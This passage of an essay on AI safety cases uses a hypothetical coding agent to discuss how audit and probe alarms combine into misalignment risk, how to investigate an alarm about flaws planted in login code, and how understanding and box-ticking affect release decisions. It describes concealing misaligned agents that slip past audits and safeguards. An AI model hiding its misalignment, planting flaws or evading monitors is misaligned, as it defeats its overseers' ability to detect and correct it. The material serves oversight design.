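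| Audit | Probe B | Probability of misalignment | Probability of harm, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Alarm | Pass | 28% | 0.3% |
| Pass | Alarm | 27% | 7.4% |
| Alarm | Alarm | 97% | 1.7% |

After one alarm and one pass, the probability of misalignment is nearly three times the company's initial 10%, so the pass doesn't cancel the alarm. A majority vote among several methods would hide this.

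The kind of disagreement matters too. If only the audit raises an alarm, a misaligned agent is almost certainly of the ordinary kind, which the safeguards are good at stopping. If only the probe does, more than half of the misaligned agents that fit this pattern are concealing, so the risk is over 20 times higher. It is even higher than after two alarms, because an agent that the audit can catch is usually one that the safeguards can stop. (The company would reject the agent after two alarms in any case.)

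But an agent with one alarm is still more likely to be sound than misaligned, and about 10% of sound agents would set off at least one alarm. The company therefore needs a way to investigate alarms. Suppose the audit finds nothing, but probe B raises an alarm on 12 tasks, all involving login code.

1. The company first checks that the results concern the same version of the agent and the same kind of work. The auditor may never have looked at login code.
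2. It lists explanations and finds a test for each. The agent may be planting flaws, or the probe may react to any text about passwords and break-ins. Running the probe on similar tasks by an agent with a known honest record would help to separate the two.
3. It looks for evidence that doesn't share the weaknesses of the audit or the probe. Specialist reviewers could examine the 12 programs, mixed with others so that they don't know which ones raised alarms.
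4. Until it has an explanation, it treats the alarm as real. If it can't find one by a deadline set in advance, it keeps the agent off login code or doesn't release it.
5. If the alarm turns out to be false, the company records it and adds it to the probe's false-alarm rate. It doesn't raise the threshold until the agent passes.

The second step uses what Lee and colleagues call a root-cause argument, in which a developer tests competing explanations for a failure before claiming to have fixed it. In one of their examples, engineers consider whether a memory leak, corrupted data or overheating is causing crashes, and accept the first explanation only after an update to the memory system stops the crashes. Lee and colleagues warn that this reasoning is prone to confirmation bias. The company will want the alarm to be false, so someone outside the agent's team should choose the tests.

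Some disagreements are about whether a piece of evidence is valid. If the steering check brings out flaws that random steering doesn't, the company has to drop the claim in node 2.1 rather than average those flaws with the clean work sample. If the steering itself fails, the company can still use the work sample, but it can no longer answer the strongest defeater.

### Making understanding part of the decision

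A safety case this detailed is useful only if the decision-maker understands it. In the past, a good case was fairly strong evidence that somebody understood it. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues argued that this is no longer safe to assume, because companies are under pressure to release quickly and AI can write a convincing document that no one involved has thought through. They propose making understanding an explicit part of the decision, with its own evidence.

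The proposal has two parts. An "understanding basis" adds further checks to the safety case, such as whether it fits with what experts in other fields know. The decision-maker then writes a "personal understanding statement", a small safety case for the claim that they understand enough to decide. They must understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why the company is considering this decision rather than an alternative. RobotCorp, for instance, might have sped up its programming by training its engineers instead.

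For each of these, the decision-maker has to show five abilities. Tests for the coding agent's risk owner might look like this:

| Ability | Test |
|---|---|
| Explain | Describe the case to a colleague, who then has to repeat it without help |
| Reason | Work out why a failed steering check undermines the work sample |
| Predict | Write down what will happen to the risk if the company loses probe B, before seeing the answer |
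| Challenge | Find an error that an expert has planted in the case |
| Revise | Say what would have to change if the agent were to edit payment code |

The prediction test would identify a risk owner who had read only the summary. Losing the probe leaves ten times as much risk as losing the audit, but someone who knows only that the two have similar miss rates might guess that losing either would matter equally.

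The statement lists what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether the decision depends on it. The head of security may not know how probe B computes its scores, which is fine if the probe's miss rates are reliable. But it would be a serious gap if they didn't know that both tests' miss rates come from the same model organisms. The decision-maker can rely on other people's understanding but has to say why. In a large company, the chief executive might rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how anyone could justify that much deference.

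One of the extra checks looks for "felicitous falsehoods", which are simplifications that aren't literally true but are true enough to help. The RobotCorp team examined four candidates from DeepMind's argument, such as treating an AI's stealth as equivalent to a person's, and accepted none. The coding agent's case also makes a simplification, dividing misaligned agents into just two kinds. If 1% of misaligned agents belonged to a third kind that always gets past the audit, the probe and the safeguards, the probability of harm would rise from 0.03% to about 0.15%, above the company's limit. The simplification is therefore not true enough for this decision unless the company can show that such agents are rarer than that.

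The evidence for the proposal is thin. Four people tried it on RobotCorp over 12 weeks, playing safety experts and decision-makers, with help from the person who had devised the method. They found it useful. A case for general use of the agent had looked impossible, so they limited the agent to one team, added safeguards, and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in the safety work. Writing the personal statements also made them admit gaps in their own understanding. But the trial had no comparison group, and 12 weeks of careful thought might have led to the same changes without the method. The participants also devised tests of understanding but never took them, so nobody knows whether people who pass make better decisions.

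### Box-ticking

Any template can turn into a form that people fill in without thinking. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety arguments into hard standards, because a safety case is supposed to fit a particular system and change with it. They report that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research goes further, and thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development.

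Lee and colleagues argue for using templates. Engineers have usually written each safety case from scratch, which takes experts and time. AI models change too quickly for this, and the people assessing them often have no experience of safety cases. A template also makes omissions easier to notice, because they appear as blank cells instead of missing paragraphs, but it can make a bad answer look complete.

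The RobotCorp study contains a small example. Barrett and colleagues use "pathological coherence" for a case that fits together only because its authors left out awkward facts. To find it, they ask, among other things, whether the case works only because its authors narrowed the system's boundary, and whether dissenting views were played down. The RobotCorp team had restricted the agent to one department and left misuse to a separate safety case, yet its entire entry on pathological coherence is "None identified." There may have been good reasons for both choices, and the draft was unfinished, but the entry doesn't show whether anyone checked.

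The company can make this harder in the coding agent's safety case. It can require a reason for every "none", and let authors add or remove nodes as long as they explain why. It can also assign the "strongest defeater" column to someone who didn't write the claims and gains nothing from the agent's release.

Planting errors in the safety case before review can also test the reviewers. If they find 6 of 10 planted errors and 9 real ones, they are catching about 60%, so the case probably had about 15 real errors, of which 6 remain. This estimate of the remaining errors is too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones, which is likely when the real ones come from assumptions that the authors and reviewers share.
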